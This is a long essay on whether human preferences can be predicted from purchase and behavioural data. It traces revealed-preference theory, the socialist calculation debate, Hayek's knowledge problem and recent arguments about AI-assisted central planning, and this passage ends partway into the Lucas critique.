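# Can human preferences be predicted from behavioural data? Evidence on their complexity, stability and openness to manipulation

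## What it means to predict a preference, and why the question matters

In economics, a preference is a person's ranking of options, such as coffee above tea, or a small flat near work above a larger one further out. Nobody can observe a ranking directly, but shops, banks, streaming services and governments hold behavioural data, which are records of what people bought, watched or signed up for. Predicting preferences means inferring people's rankings from these records, then using the rankings to forecast choices they have not yet made. Economists have argued for about a century over whether anyone could do this well enough to run an economy on the results.

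How much could a stranger learn about what a household wants from a year of purchases on its supermarket loyalty card? Two adults and a teenager share the card. Most weeks they buy the same brand of ground coffee, a box of tea, bread and milk, and in summer they add a tub of peppermint ice cream. They buy no bread for three weeks in March, and they buy wasabi paste only once, a single jar in June.

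### From the receipt to the ranking

Suppose coffee costs £4 a bag and tea £2 a box, and a household spends £12 on two of each. For the same money, it could have bought one bag and four boxes, or three bags and no tea. An economist infers that the household ranks what it bought at least as high as the other combinations it could afford. This inferred ranking is called a revealed preference, and it relies on the assumption that people choose what they rank highest among the things they can afford. If another week's shopping implied the reverse, no single ranking would fit both weeks' purchases. Economists test real purchases for such contradictions.

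A utility function u represents a person's ranking by giving every option a number, so that u(x) is at least as large as u(y) exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y. Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that such a function exists if the ranking is complete (the person can compare any two options), transitive (if they rank cherries above blueberries and blueberries above strawberries, they also rank cherries above strawberries) and meets a technical condition that rules out certain jumps. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for coffee, tea and juice represent the same ranking as 900, 7 and 0.5. Utility in this sense is not pleasure or usefulness, and people do not try to accumulate it.

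Once we know u, we can predict what a household will buy by calculation. At prices p and with an amount m to spend, its individual demand is the bundle of goods x that has the highest u(x) among those it can afford (p·x ≤ m). Repeating the calculation with the price of tea doubled gives a forecast of what the household would buy in a future week at that price. Aggregate demand is the sum of all households' demands, and is mostly what a baker or a ministry of food would want to know.

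*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts the technique's odd history. Paul Samuelson began the programme in 1938 because he wanted to rid economics of utility, which he thought nobody could measure. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a strengthened version of Samuelson's restrictions on choice implied the same things about demand as the old utility theory. Then in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices, so the programme ended up providing tools for estimating the utility it was meant to eliminate. Economists now typically pick a family of utility functions, fit its parameters to observed choices, and use the fitted function to predict choices in situations they haven't observed.

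All of this assumes that the household took what it ranked highest, and the loyalty card data give two reasons to doubt that. The first is that the household may have been unable to buy what it preferred. In Hausman's example, Jill ranks bread above a banana but goes home with the banana, because the shop has run out of bread or because she cannot afford it. Three weeks without bread may likewise be due to an empty shelf rather than a change of taste. A supermarket that also keeps stock records can correct for empty shelves fairly easily.

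Choices based on false beliefs are harder to interpret. Beck borrows a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it to be avocado cream. Sam's choice came from a preference together with a false belief, so anyone who concludes that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will predict the next meal wrongly. The same problem arises if somebody misread the label on the June jar. Sometimes an analyst can guess whether a preference or a mistaken belief explains a choice. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) discusses people who accept a lower payoff in order to bet that a coin will break its recent run. It is far more plausible that they think the other side is "due" than that they like betting on change. But that diagnosis relies on what everybody knows about coins and money, and no such check is available for most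 goods on a receipt.

Even a long and perfectly consistent record of someone's choices would not establish what they want. In *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who has a clear notion of what they desire but, through some fault or bad rule of thumb, systematically picks the option that gives them least of it. A utility function can fit these choices perfectly and still misrepresent the person's desires. The case is extreme and invented, but it shows the difference between predicting what people will choose and predicting what they want. A shop could use this customer's record to decide what to stock, but an institution that used it to give the customer what they want would consistently fail while reading the data as evidence of success.

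Some economists and philosophers reject this distinction because they think a preference, in economics, is just a pattern in what someone chooses, and that talk of a ranking in the head adds nothing. Beck rejects this view, and Hausman, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), calls it "completely untenable". The wasabi case seems enough to side with them, because learning what was in the bowl changed Sam's choices but not Sam's preferences.

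The obvious alternative is to ask people what they prefer. The ranking they report is called a stated preference. A survey can cover things that tills don't record, such as the bread people would have bought, the jar they regret buying, or a product nobody sells yet. It can also separate the preferences of the three people who share the card. If only the teenager wants the ice cream, the "household's preference" will change when the teenager leaves home, even though nobody has changed their mind. But respondents give up nothing by answering, and they may never have considered the matter before. In that case the survey records a constructed preference, which they formed while answering and might not have formed if the question had been worded differently.

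### Simple, predictable, stable

Arguments about whether "preferences can be predicted" often run together three properties that can come apart.

Preferences are simple if a short rule describes them. "Coffee above tea" is a short rule, but it fails the first time someone who usually prefers coffee drinks tea to keep calm before an important meeting. Thoma uses a case like this to show that a consistent ranking has to run over finely described options, such as tea before a meeting and coffee on a quiet day. The description then grows with every circumstance that matters. Hausman points out that if options are described finely enough, nobody ever counts as inconsistent, because no two choices are between the same things. The theory then rules out no choice, so it can't predict any. How simple preferences are therefore depends partly on the people who hold them and partly on how much detail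 an observer is willing to write down.

Preferences are predictable if someone with the data can guess the choices by any rule, including one far too long for a human to read. A household's shopping might depend on school holidays, an allergy, the weather and who is coming to dinner. No economist could fit a rule for all of that on a page, but a statistical model with millions of parameters might still predict most of the basket.

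Preferences are stable under influence if they stay the same when somebody tries to change them. This differs from stability over time, because people's tastes change as they age or have children, even when nobody is trying to influence them.

Suppose the household buys its usual brand of coffee in 50 weeks out of 52. Predicting that it will buy the same brand again is simple and very accurate. Yet the habit may depend only on the brand being at eye level, and a free sample or a rearranged shelf could quickly end it. The forecast was tested over a year in which nobody tried to change the habit, so its accuracy doesn't show how easily the habit could be changed.

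A neighbour who tosses a coin each morning to decide between tea and coffee is the reverse case. The rule fits in one line and no advertisement will shift it, but the best possible forecaster, with a lifetime of data, gets half the mornings right. (Ten thousand such neighbours, each with their own coin, are another matter. On about nineteen mornings in twenty, the number choosing tea will fall within a hundred of 5,000.)

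Accurately predicting what people buy does not establish that their preferences are simple, and it is weak evidence that those preferences would stay the same. This matters more to someone who decides what every shop stocks, and so changes the conditions that produced the data, than to a supermarket whose customers will see roughly the same shelves next month.

### The calculation debate

Economists first took up that second situation in the socialist calculation debate. It began when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a state owning all the means of production could not use them rationally. He worried less about consumer goods, because he thought people would still swap their rations, and the administration would have to take notice if one cigar came to trade for five cigarettes. But even if it knew exactly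 which goods people most urgently needed, it would have no prices for steel or machinery, since nobody traded them, so it could not tell whether a new railway was worth its cost.

Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that a planning board could find those prices by trial and error. Chattopadhyay (2005), in *Capitalism as socialism*, explains that Lange kept a real market for consumer goods and had the board set prices only for capital goods and other resources apart from labour, adjusting them until supply met demand. Lange's board never has to predict what consumers want, because they show it by what they buy. Many economists thought this had settled the debate. Denis (2014), in *Economic calculation*, cites a 1948 survey that found general agreement that Mises's argument, on at least one reading, lacked force.

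In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) shifted the dispute to the question of knowledge. He wrote that finding the best use of resources is only a matter of logic if we start from "a given system of preferences" and complete knowledge of the available means, but that no single mind is ever given such data.

Consumer demand thus became a second problem, alongside production. Kuznicki, a historian and former Cato Institute editor, gives the example of the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, whose methods allocated labour efficiently once someone had supplied a list of consumer goods and quantities. His mathematics did not cover where that list should come from.

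In the autumn of 1940, Lange promised to answer an earlier critique by Hayek. According to *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (Kowalik, 1987), he did so a quarter of a century later. His answer was the computer, and in a 1967 passage reproduced on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he wrote that an electronic machine could solve the equations in under a second. The blog also quotes Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, who expects big data to make a planned economy achievable after all.

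*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the most careful recent version of this idea, though it is chiefly about who should control decisions inside and between firms. In its example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive that a certain customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but machine learning on Walmart's sales data can now reverse that advantage. The example illustrates the idea well, but it concerns a flavour already on sale, at a price the customer has seen, in a shop the customer can leave. A central system, meaning any single body or program that decides production or allocation for a whole population from its own model of what people want, would also have to judge demand for things nobody has yet offered, and the example offers little evidence about that.

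### Three views

Those who think such a system could work believe that people's wants exist before they reach the shop and recur from week to week. On this view, enough receipts, searches and survey answers will show what those wants are accurately enough to plan by, and more data and better models will correct the remaining errors.

Hayek's successors argue that there is no complete set of preferences to collect. In their view, much of what people know about their own wants is tacit, meaning they use it without being able to put it fully into words, and some of it does not exist until they choose. Kuznicki's evidence is that most people have walked into a shop and bought a product they had never heard of, which a list of their wants written that morning would not have included.

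According to the third view, preferences are so easily changed that a system able to predict them would also be creating them. The system would determine what people see, people would come to want what they saw, and its predictions would come true partly for that reason. Accurate predictions would then be poor evidence that people were getting what they originally wanted.

Critics of planning sometimes argue both that people's wants are too deeply buried for an outsider to learn and that an outsider could steer them. These objections are in some tension, because it is harder to see how an outsider could steer wants precisely without knowing them, although an advertiser can create a new want without knowing much about the old ones. Evidence can bear on three narrower questions: whether people's choices are consistent enough to imply a ranking that existed beforehand; how well a model fitted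 to old choices predicts choices involving new goods and new circumstances, for one person or for a population; and how much, and for how long, people's wants change when someone who can predict them tries to change them.

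## The case that preferences are regular enough for a central system to learn

Someone who switches to tea after years of drinking only coffee seems to have changed tastes. If such changes were unpredictable, a central system could not plan far ahead, however much data it had. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should stop explaining behaviour by changes in taste. They proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men". When purchases change, they argued, economists should look for a change in prices, in income, or in what people have learned from their own past consumption.

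### Fixed tastes behind changing purchases

Stigler and Becker assume that a household ranks things it produces for itself, using shop-bought goods and its own time and skill, rather than ranking the goods themselves, as in the usual theory. These things have no market price, but each has a "shadow price", the money and time the household must spend to produce one more unit.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want, which looks like a taste growing stronger. Stigler and Becker instead suppose that people want music appreciation (M) and produce it from hours of listening (t) and musical skill (S), so that M = M(t, S). They call this skill a form of "consumption capital". Past listening and education build it up, and a skilled listener gets more out of each hour.

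Suppose a beginner needs four hours to get the appreciation of music that an experienced listener gets in one, and values an hour at £10. As the beginner gains skill, the shadow price of that much appreciation (the value of the time it takes) falls from £40 to £10. The listener then consumes more of it, just as shoppers buy more coffee when it gets cheaper, even though the listener's ranking of music against everything else has not changed. Listening hours rise only if the listener wants more than four times as much appreciation at the lower price, because the same amount now takes a quarter of the time.

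Harmful addictions work in reverse. The more heroin someone has used, the more they need to produce the same euphoria. If this barely reduces their demand for euphoria, they will buy more heroin while getting less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker's account of habit could explain why the household with the loyalty card kept buying the same coffee. Comparing shops takes effort, so the household does better to search occasionally and return to the same supplier in between. Let C be the cost of a search, p the price of the coffee, and δ the fraction by which the price paid drifts above the best available with each purchase. The cheapest policy is to search once every √(2C/(δp)) purchases. For a £4 bag, a search that takes £2 worth of time, and a drift of 1%, this means searching once every ten bags. A planner who knew these three numbers could predict roughly when the household would next compare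 shops.

An article on Mises Daily, a libertarian economics site, objects that this theory rules out changes of taste by definition, relabelling them as changes in consumption capital. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. But the objection has force, because if an economist can add unobserved skill to the model whenever someone's purchases change, the model will fit any purchases. The model can be tested only when that skill is measured independently.

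Behavioural data can help reveal the past experiences that shape people's choices. For example, musical skill depends on past listening, which a streaming service records. Stigler and Becker were not arguing for planning, but their theory describes a world very favourable to a planner, in which everyone shares one fixed ranking and people differ mainly in their circumstances and histories, many of which leave records.

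The theory is some help even with new products, which are the hardest case for a planner. In the theory, a new product is another means of producing something people already want. Stigler and Becker note that jewellery may compete with large cars, furs and elaborate parties, because all of them supply social distinction. But a planner who knows that people want distinction still doesn't know how much of it a new necklace will provide, and it is hard to see how the planner could find out before people had worn it.

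Sales can also change while tastes stay fixed. Stigler and Becker argue that advertising changes what people buy by persuading them, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product gives them more of what they want for their money. The planner therefore has to forecast beliefs as well as tastes.

### A plan that follows sales

A planner might not need a theory of tastes at all. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Cockshott and Cottrell set out methods for planning a whole economy by computer. They restated the scheme more briefly in *Economic planning, computers and labor values* (2003).

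In their economy, workers receive labour tokens, roughly one for each hour they work, less a flat tax that pays for investment and public services. Planners choose how much of each consumer good to produce in the coming period and mark each good with its labour value, which is the total labour needed to make it and its materials. A marketing authority puts the goods on sale, then raises the price of anything that runs short and cuts the price of anything that piles up, until supply and demand roughly balance. The resulting prices are called market-clearing prices. The planners then divide each good's market-clearing price by its labour value, order more of the goods whose ratio is above average and less of those below it, and start again.

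Suppose a bag of coffee takes 30 minutes of labour to produce, but the authority has to raise its price to 36 minutes' worth of tokens to stop the shelves emptying. The ratio of price to labour is then 1.2. A box of tea takes 20 minutes but sells out only once the price drops to 15, giving a ratio of 0.75. If the average ratio is 1, the next plan will include more coffee and less tea. The extra coffee should bring its price down towards 30 minutes. In the long run every ratio should settle at 1, with each good's price equal to the labour it takes to make.

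This procedure follows sales and needs no model of any individual. The authority doesn't have to know who bought the coffee or why, or whether that person's choices fit a consistent ranking. Cockshott and Cottrell say that planners need not anticipate demand perfectly, because later rounds correct the errors. Planners do calculate in advance the steel, flour and labour that a given list of consumer goods will require. In Lange's system, the board balances even these inputs by trial and error.

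Soviet planning fell short on the production side. According to figures that Cockshott and Cottrell cite, the state planning agency Gosplan balanced only about 2,000 goods in its annual plans in the mid-1980s. The ministries and the supply agency brought the total to around 200,000, out of 24 million different products in the economy. Cockshott and Cottrell calculate that working out labour values for ten million products by the textbook method would take a fast computer more than three thousand years. But each product uses only a small share of the others as inputs, and an approximate method that exploits this would take the same computer about six seconds.

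The scheme therefore requires only that total demand change slowly enough for this period's prices to be a useful guide to the next period's output. The trade-off is that it measures demand only for goods already on sale. A product that has never been sold has no market-clearing price and therefore no ratio, so somebody has to guess whether to make it and how much to make at first. Mistaken purchases also count as demand, so a jar of wasabi that somebody bought as avocado cream raises the ratio for wasabi.

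### Predicting demand before the sale

Jack Ma's claim is more ambitious than Cockshott and Cottrell's, because his planners would know demand beforehand instead of correcting output after each round of sales. Fudan Financial Review (2018) reports that he told a forum of Zhejiang business people in 2016 that the planned economy would grow over the next thirty years, because access to data might let us find the market's invisible hand. In the longer passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Ma distinguishes this from Soviet planning and says that big data will make it "possible to plan and predict market forces".

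This was a forecast from a businessman whose company collects such data, and he offered an analogy with the market rather than a test. The Fudan article calls him half right and half wrong, arguing that big data's usefulness for planning conflicts with the information the data contain. The worry may be that Alibaba's records are informative because its customers could have bought something else. If people could buy only what the plan provided, the next year's records would reveal much less about what they wanted.

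Wang and Li's *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* offers a more detailed proposal that keeps markets. Boing Boing's *Chinese economists say Big Data can replace markets in planned economies* (2017) describes it as a hybrid in which the state owns all substantial assets and runs managed platforms modelled on eBay, Alibaba and app stores, while machine learning informs the central plan. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, whose doubts appear in the Elcano Royal Institute's *100 years after the Russian Revolution*, questioned how innovative such an economy could be. He also pointed out that collecting data is different from using them sensibly, as many failed government IT projects have shown.

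Supporters of planning can answer that some large organisations already use such data sensibly. Walmart and Amazon sell goods in a market, but inside each company managers and software allocate stock to warehouses, which don't bid against one another for it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite several writers, including Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, who see such corporations as an infrastructure that socialists could use.

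From 1987 Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, where staff could then see sales of each product as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating replenishment orders for each store, and central managers, rather than shop managers, chose what each shop stocked and how much. The biscuit chain Mrs. Fields went further in the 1980s, with a system that used forecasts of customer traffic to schedule each shop's dough mixing, baking and even free samples. Amazon's idea of "anticipatory shipping" is to move goods towards customers before they order.

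These cases show that a central organisation can manage an enormous range of products for millions of people it never meets, however accurate its individual forecasts are. They are weaker evidence about planning a whole economy because, as with the peppermint ice cream, the products are already on sale and the customers can leave. If a central system replaced all the shops, customers would have no rival to switch to. Walmart also negotiates prices with manufacturers and learns about its mistakes from falling sales.

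### When headquarters should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig try to specify when central control beats local control. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each can put in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds. Those who could do well without the others get a larger share, and so have more reason to make the effort. Ownership of the cafés affects these shares because it determines what each party could do alone.

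The result depends on the coordination gain, λ, and local autonomy, α. The coordination gain is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together, so a λ of 1 means that joint direction adds nothing. Local autonomy is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the value of that extra effort that the manager could realise without headquarters.

Let v be the value of a little more effort when one manager and headquarters work together with one café. The bargaining rule, the Shapley value, gives each party the average of what it adds to the group across every order in which the parties could join. The manager gets one-sixth of the extra value created with only headquarters, half of the extra value the manager creates alone, and a share of what all three create together. That last share is the same whoever owns the cafés.

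- If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's incentive from the first two terms is λv/6, because a manager without a café produces nothing solo.
- If the managers own their cafés, it is v/6 + αv/2.

Managers have a stronger incentive under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership strengthens everyone's incentives and produces a larger total surplus. When α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so joint direction has to make a manager's effort more than 60% more productive. With full autonomy (α = 1), the threshold is 4. Central ownership can still produce the larger surplus below the threshold if headquarters' own investment is valuable enough.

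Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection to the model by treating each manager's local knowledge as an asset and assuming that a café is worthless to anyone without that knowledge. If the knowledge is stuck in the manager's head, headquarters can own the building and ovens but not the knowledge that makes them useful. When one manager and headquarters work together, owning the other manager's café then adds nothing, so they can no longer count on the coordination gain when they bargain. Central ownership leaves headquarters with the same incentives as before and takes away the managers' ability to earn anything on their own, so local ownership gives the larger surplus.

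AI changes the answer by making the knowledge codifiable, so people can write it down or store it in a model and transfer it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to digitised records, systems that learn experienced workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and patterns that no human would have found. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the coordination gain returns and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

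In their ice cream example, the freezer's owner needs the shopkeeper as long as only the shopkeeper knows that the customer is loyal to peppermint. Once headquarters in Bentonville can learn this from till records, it can order the ice cream itself and coordinate deliveries to every other shop at the same time.

Headquarters must also be able to process this information. If it can process only K of N similar managers' businesses, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For a hundred cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold for λ is about 1.2 if headquarters can process them all and about 2.4 if it can process half. Better AI lowers the threshold by raising K.

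### From managers to consumers

The model is about who should own a firm's assets. Customers take no part in the bargaining, and their preferences appear only as something a manager might know. Commentators have still applied the argument to governments. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) quotes the columnist Thomas Edsall, who wrote that AI "blasts a gaping hole in Hayek's thesis" and makes central planning possible for governments or, more likely, corporations. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, has "quibbles" about the leap from such a model to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He adds that AI could also move knowledge away from the centre. For example, it might give the owner of a single restaurant the tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains held at the franchise's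 headquarters.

The model could be extended to consumers by treating households as the local managers, which suits Stigler and Becker's picture of the household as a small producer. But a household needs little help from a headquarters to cook and enjoy its dinner, so its α would be close to 1. For two such households to meet the condition, joint direction would have to make each one's efforts nearly four times as productive, and it is hard to see how it could do that for dinner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it would not prove that households should be left to decide for themselves. It does suggest that the case for centralising a supply chain doesn't automatically apply to centralising the choice of what to eat. A planner could learn what households want and leave the choice to them, but the formula doesn't measure how accurately anyone could learn it.

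Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect some decisions to stay local. People on the spot can act faster than a distant controller, which matters when milliseconds count, and they may do better in periods of turbulence or innovation. Competition and privacy law can block centralisation even where it would be efficient, and people may simply want a human judge or therapist. Some knowledge is also hard to codify, particularly knowledge of rare cases that leave little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply this to consumers, writing that machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly and that predictive models do less well when preferences are highly idiosyncratic.

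If Stigler and Becker are right, that last exception should be small, because an odd-looking basket comes from ordinary wants and an unusual history, which more data would reveal. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect the exceptions to shrink, but for a different reason. In their conference slides, they answer the point about limits on codification with "Yes – but fights the premise of the workshop!", the premise being AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. That is a fair answer at a workshop on such AI. It assumes that the machine could learn an unusual person's preferences at least as well as a shopkeeper could, but leaves open how much either could learn before the person has chosen.

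## The case that preferences cannot be collected because they are tacit and formed in choosing

Hayek's successors argue that some of what a planner needs to know does not exist until somebody chooses. They trace this view to his 1945 paper, although consumers hardly appear in it. Hayek's examples are a shipper who fills half-empty tramp steamers, an estate agent who deals in temporary opportunities, and a trader who profits from local differences in commodity prices. He wrote little about people's wants beyond saying that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends.

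### Hayek's argument in steps

The 1945 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To use resources well, somebody has to know the particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is standing idle and how much each person wants one thing rather than another.
2. Each person knows a few of these circumstances, and nobody knows them all.
3. Many of them last only briefly, so people have to act on them quickly.
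4. A central authority would receive them as statistics. To compile statistics, officials lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the right decision may depend on those details.
5. The centre therefore has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", and prices give him the information he needs about the rest of the economy.

Later writers in this tradition rely on two further premises, which the paper barely hints at:

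6. People cannot put some of what they know into words.
7. Some of what a planner needs to know comes into being only when a person faces a real choice at a real price.

Hayek illustrates the role of prices with tin. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because somebody has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone. Its price rises, and tens of thousands of users make do with less, though hardly any of them know the reason. Nobody has to work out beforehand which users could most easily manage without tin, because the users work that out for themselves when they see the new price.

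Hayek also warned planners against reading too much into steady totals. He thought that a town's bread supply, for example, barely changes from month to month mainly because people keep adjusting, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver, rather than because random ups and downs cancel out. If a planner took over the market and stopped these adjustments, the supply might become less steady. This argument is more convincing for a few dozen suppliers than for millions of shoppers, whose separate whims do largely cancel out.

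For Hayek, even a perfect list of consumers' wants would not have been enough to work out the value of the means of production. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had written that consumers automatically value these means when they value consumer goods. Hayek replied that the value of steel also depends on how much steel there is, so only a mind that knew both the wants and the supply could work it out.

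Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. That seems right about steps 1 to 5. Those steps show that a centre relying on compiled statistics would be slower and worse informed than people on the spot, but they don't settle what a centre with better information could do.

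Modern critics make three complaints about a planner's data: there is too much of it, it is the wrong kind, and some of it does not exist yet. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, come close to making all three when they write that AI planners lack information "in the right amounts, of the right kinds, and at the right times". The complaints are worth separating because a faster computer would help only with the quantity of data.

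### Too much data

According to Robson and Tosi, a planning AI would have to model the relevant thoughts of everyone in the global economy as they occur. That is far more than planning requires. A supermarket orders roughly the right amount of bread without modelling anybody's thoughts, and a planner of consumer goods would need the same sort of forecast for many more products.

Robert Murphy made a mathematical version of the complaint in 2006, arguing that planners would have to consider an uncountable infinity of possible future products, including holidays on Mars, which no computer could do. In *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) repeat the effective reply that a market couldn't either, because it has a finite number of entrepreneurs who can each consider a finite number of ideas. They also cite Cockshott's projection that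 a supercomputer could draw up a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes, although he had tested his method only on much smaller artificial economies.

A related worry is that people's tastes vary too much to predict. Samothrakis argued in 2021 that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter and electricity, and that ordinary machine learning could forecast consumption that changes slowly. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that people want very different kinds of housing. Some would give up indoor space for a bigger garden, and some would rather have cupboards than a dishwasher. This is a good argument against building everyone the same flat, but it doesn't show that the variety is unpredictable, since records of which homes people chose and what they paid would capture much of it.

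### Data of the wrong kind

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge he meant "cannot enter into statistics", and infers that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with it. But Hayek's stated reason was that statistics lump different things together, and a loyalty card record does this much less. It can show which jar the household bought, in which shop and at what minute. Step 4 therefore describes a modern retailer's database poorly, though it described a ministry's records in 1945 well.

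The objection from tacit knowledge applies however detailed the records are. It draws on Michael Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell. Boettke and colleagues compare using such knowledge to doing a jigsaw puzzle, where people often recognise the right piece without having been able to describe it beforehand. They think entrepreneurs spot opportunities in this way. Even a planner with powerful machine learning would therefore lack this knowledge, because nobody can make it explicit.

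A preference that someone cannot put into words may still be learnable by others. Suppose a woman has tried twenty coffees, finished eight and given the rest away, and cannot say what the eight have in common. A model that knew which ones she finished, and what was in each, might still pick a ninth that she would like, because it would learn from her reactions rather than her explanations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument about codifying local knowledge depends on this possibility. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, objects that somebody must first make tacit knowledge explicit and then communicate it to the AI. That was true of programs whose rules people wrote by hand, but a model that learns from examples can often do without this step.

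The economist Lynne Kiesling, who took part in a Santa Fe Institute workshop on the calculation debate, distinguishes knowledge from data more broadly. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, she writes that knowledge consists of perception, interpretation and judgement, and that data are only what remains after people have acted on it. On this view, machines cannot judge which trade-offs are worth making, because nothing matters to them. She is right that the valuations have to come from people. But people's purchases already reveal many of their valuations, and a forecaster can use these without having preferences of its own. Her argument rules out a planner that never consults anyone, but not one that learns from what people have done.

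### Preferences that form at the moment of choice

The woman had reactions to twenty coffees because she had drunk them, but Kiesling's best example, which Davidson quotes, is about a preference that hasn't formed yet. Kiesling asks what you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, and suspects you wouldn't know. You might find out at an airport, where a can costs $1.99 and the fountain is free, or at a café in Chicago after walking five miles in the sun.

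This is a constructed preference, and psychologists have gathered much evidence that people form preferences in this way. Yet a preference can be predictable even when the person has only just formed it. Davidson accepts that an AI with local weather data and records of past behaviour might forecast the demand for cold drinks. The café owner has served many thirsty walkers, and may have a better idea than the walkers do of how many will buy a can.

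James Buchanan, in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), denied that any outsider could have this advantage, even in principle. Economists who defend markets often say that the results look like the work of an omniscient designer. Buchanan objected that this implies a designer who knew everyone's utility function could produce the same results by decree. He thought people have no complete utility function before they choose. An economist can afterwards describe their choices "as if" they had maximised one, but that function came into being through the choosing. Since participants don't know their own choices until they enter the market, he concluded that even an omniscient designer could not know them, unless people lack free will.

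The participants' ignorance of what they will choose doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A wife may know what her husband will order before he opens the menu, even if he doesn't. Buchanan therefore needs the premise about free will, but it isn't clear that it helps him, because a man who orders the fish every time may be doing so freely. A planner also doesn't need certainty, only forecasts good enough to stock the shelves. A weaker version of Buchanan's claim is more plausible. If people form their preferences while choosing, there is no complete set of preferences to collect beforehand, and a planner has to predict from how people behaved in similar situations.

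(Buchanan was also making a point about values. He wanted economists to stop treating the market as a means to an efficient result that they could define separately. On his view, a plan that delivered exactly the same goods to the same people would still lack the market's order, because nobody had traded for them. No forecast, however accurate, could refute that.)

Predicting choices from similar situations works for sparkling water on a hot day, but much less well for a new kind of product or an unfamiliar situation. Boettke and colleagues point out that somebody's wish for "basic communication" may have stayed the same for decades while the available products went from the landline to the iPhone 13. They concede that people's utility curves are not "bouncing all over the place", and say that demand shifts because the available goods and their prices keep changing. This brings them surprisingly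 close to Stigler and Becker, but it does little to help the planner, because decades of telephone bills would not have shown how much people would pay to carry a camera, a map and a record collection in one pocket.

Davidson cites Karras Lambert and Tate Fegley's observation that all the data used to train AI come from the past. Entrepreneurs also have only past data to go on, but one who puts a new phone on sale finds out whether people want it, and the sales become data that did not exist before. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that better computation cannot replace this process of competitive discovery. Acemoglu similarly says that Hayek was concerned as much with creating information as with using it. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, especially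 in logistics, but insists that "prediction is not discovery".

One possible substitute is simulation. *Deep mechanism design* (2025) describes artificial economies in which software agents learn by trial and error, allowing researchers to study situations that have never occurred. It also states that the results are only as good as the model's assumptions and its fit to real data. A planner could use simulated shoppers to work out what follows from an assumption about how much people value a pocket camera. But someone would still have to supply that assumption, and the less the product resembled earlier ones, the weaker the evidence for it would be.

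### Old purchases under new rules

A planner who took over a market economy would inherit decades of purchase records. Whether they would still be useful depends on a problem that Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), identified in the forecasting models governments used. In simplified form, those models assume that

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y describes the economy, x is government policy, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. Forecasters would estimate θ, insert a new policy x and calculate what would happen. But θ partly reflects how people have decided to behave, which depends on the policy they expect. If λ stands for the rule the government follows, θ is really θ(λ), and a change of rule changes the numbers that the forecast treats as fixed.

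Lucas applied this to a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that expect the credit to end soon have a strong reason to buy now, while firms that expect it to last can wait. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, he calculated that a short-lived credit would have about seven times the effect on investment of an equally large permanent one. The firms have the same aims and machines in both cases and differ only in their expectations.

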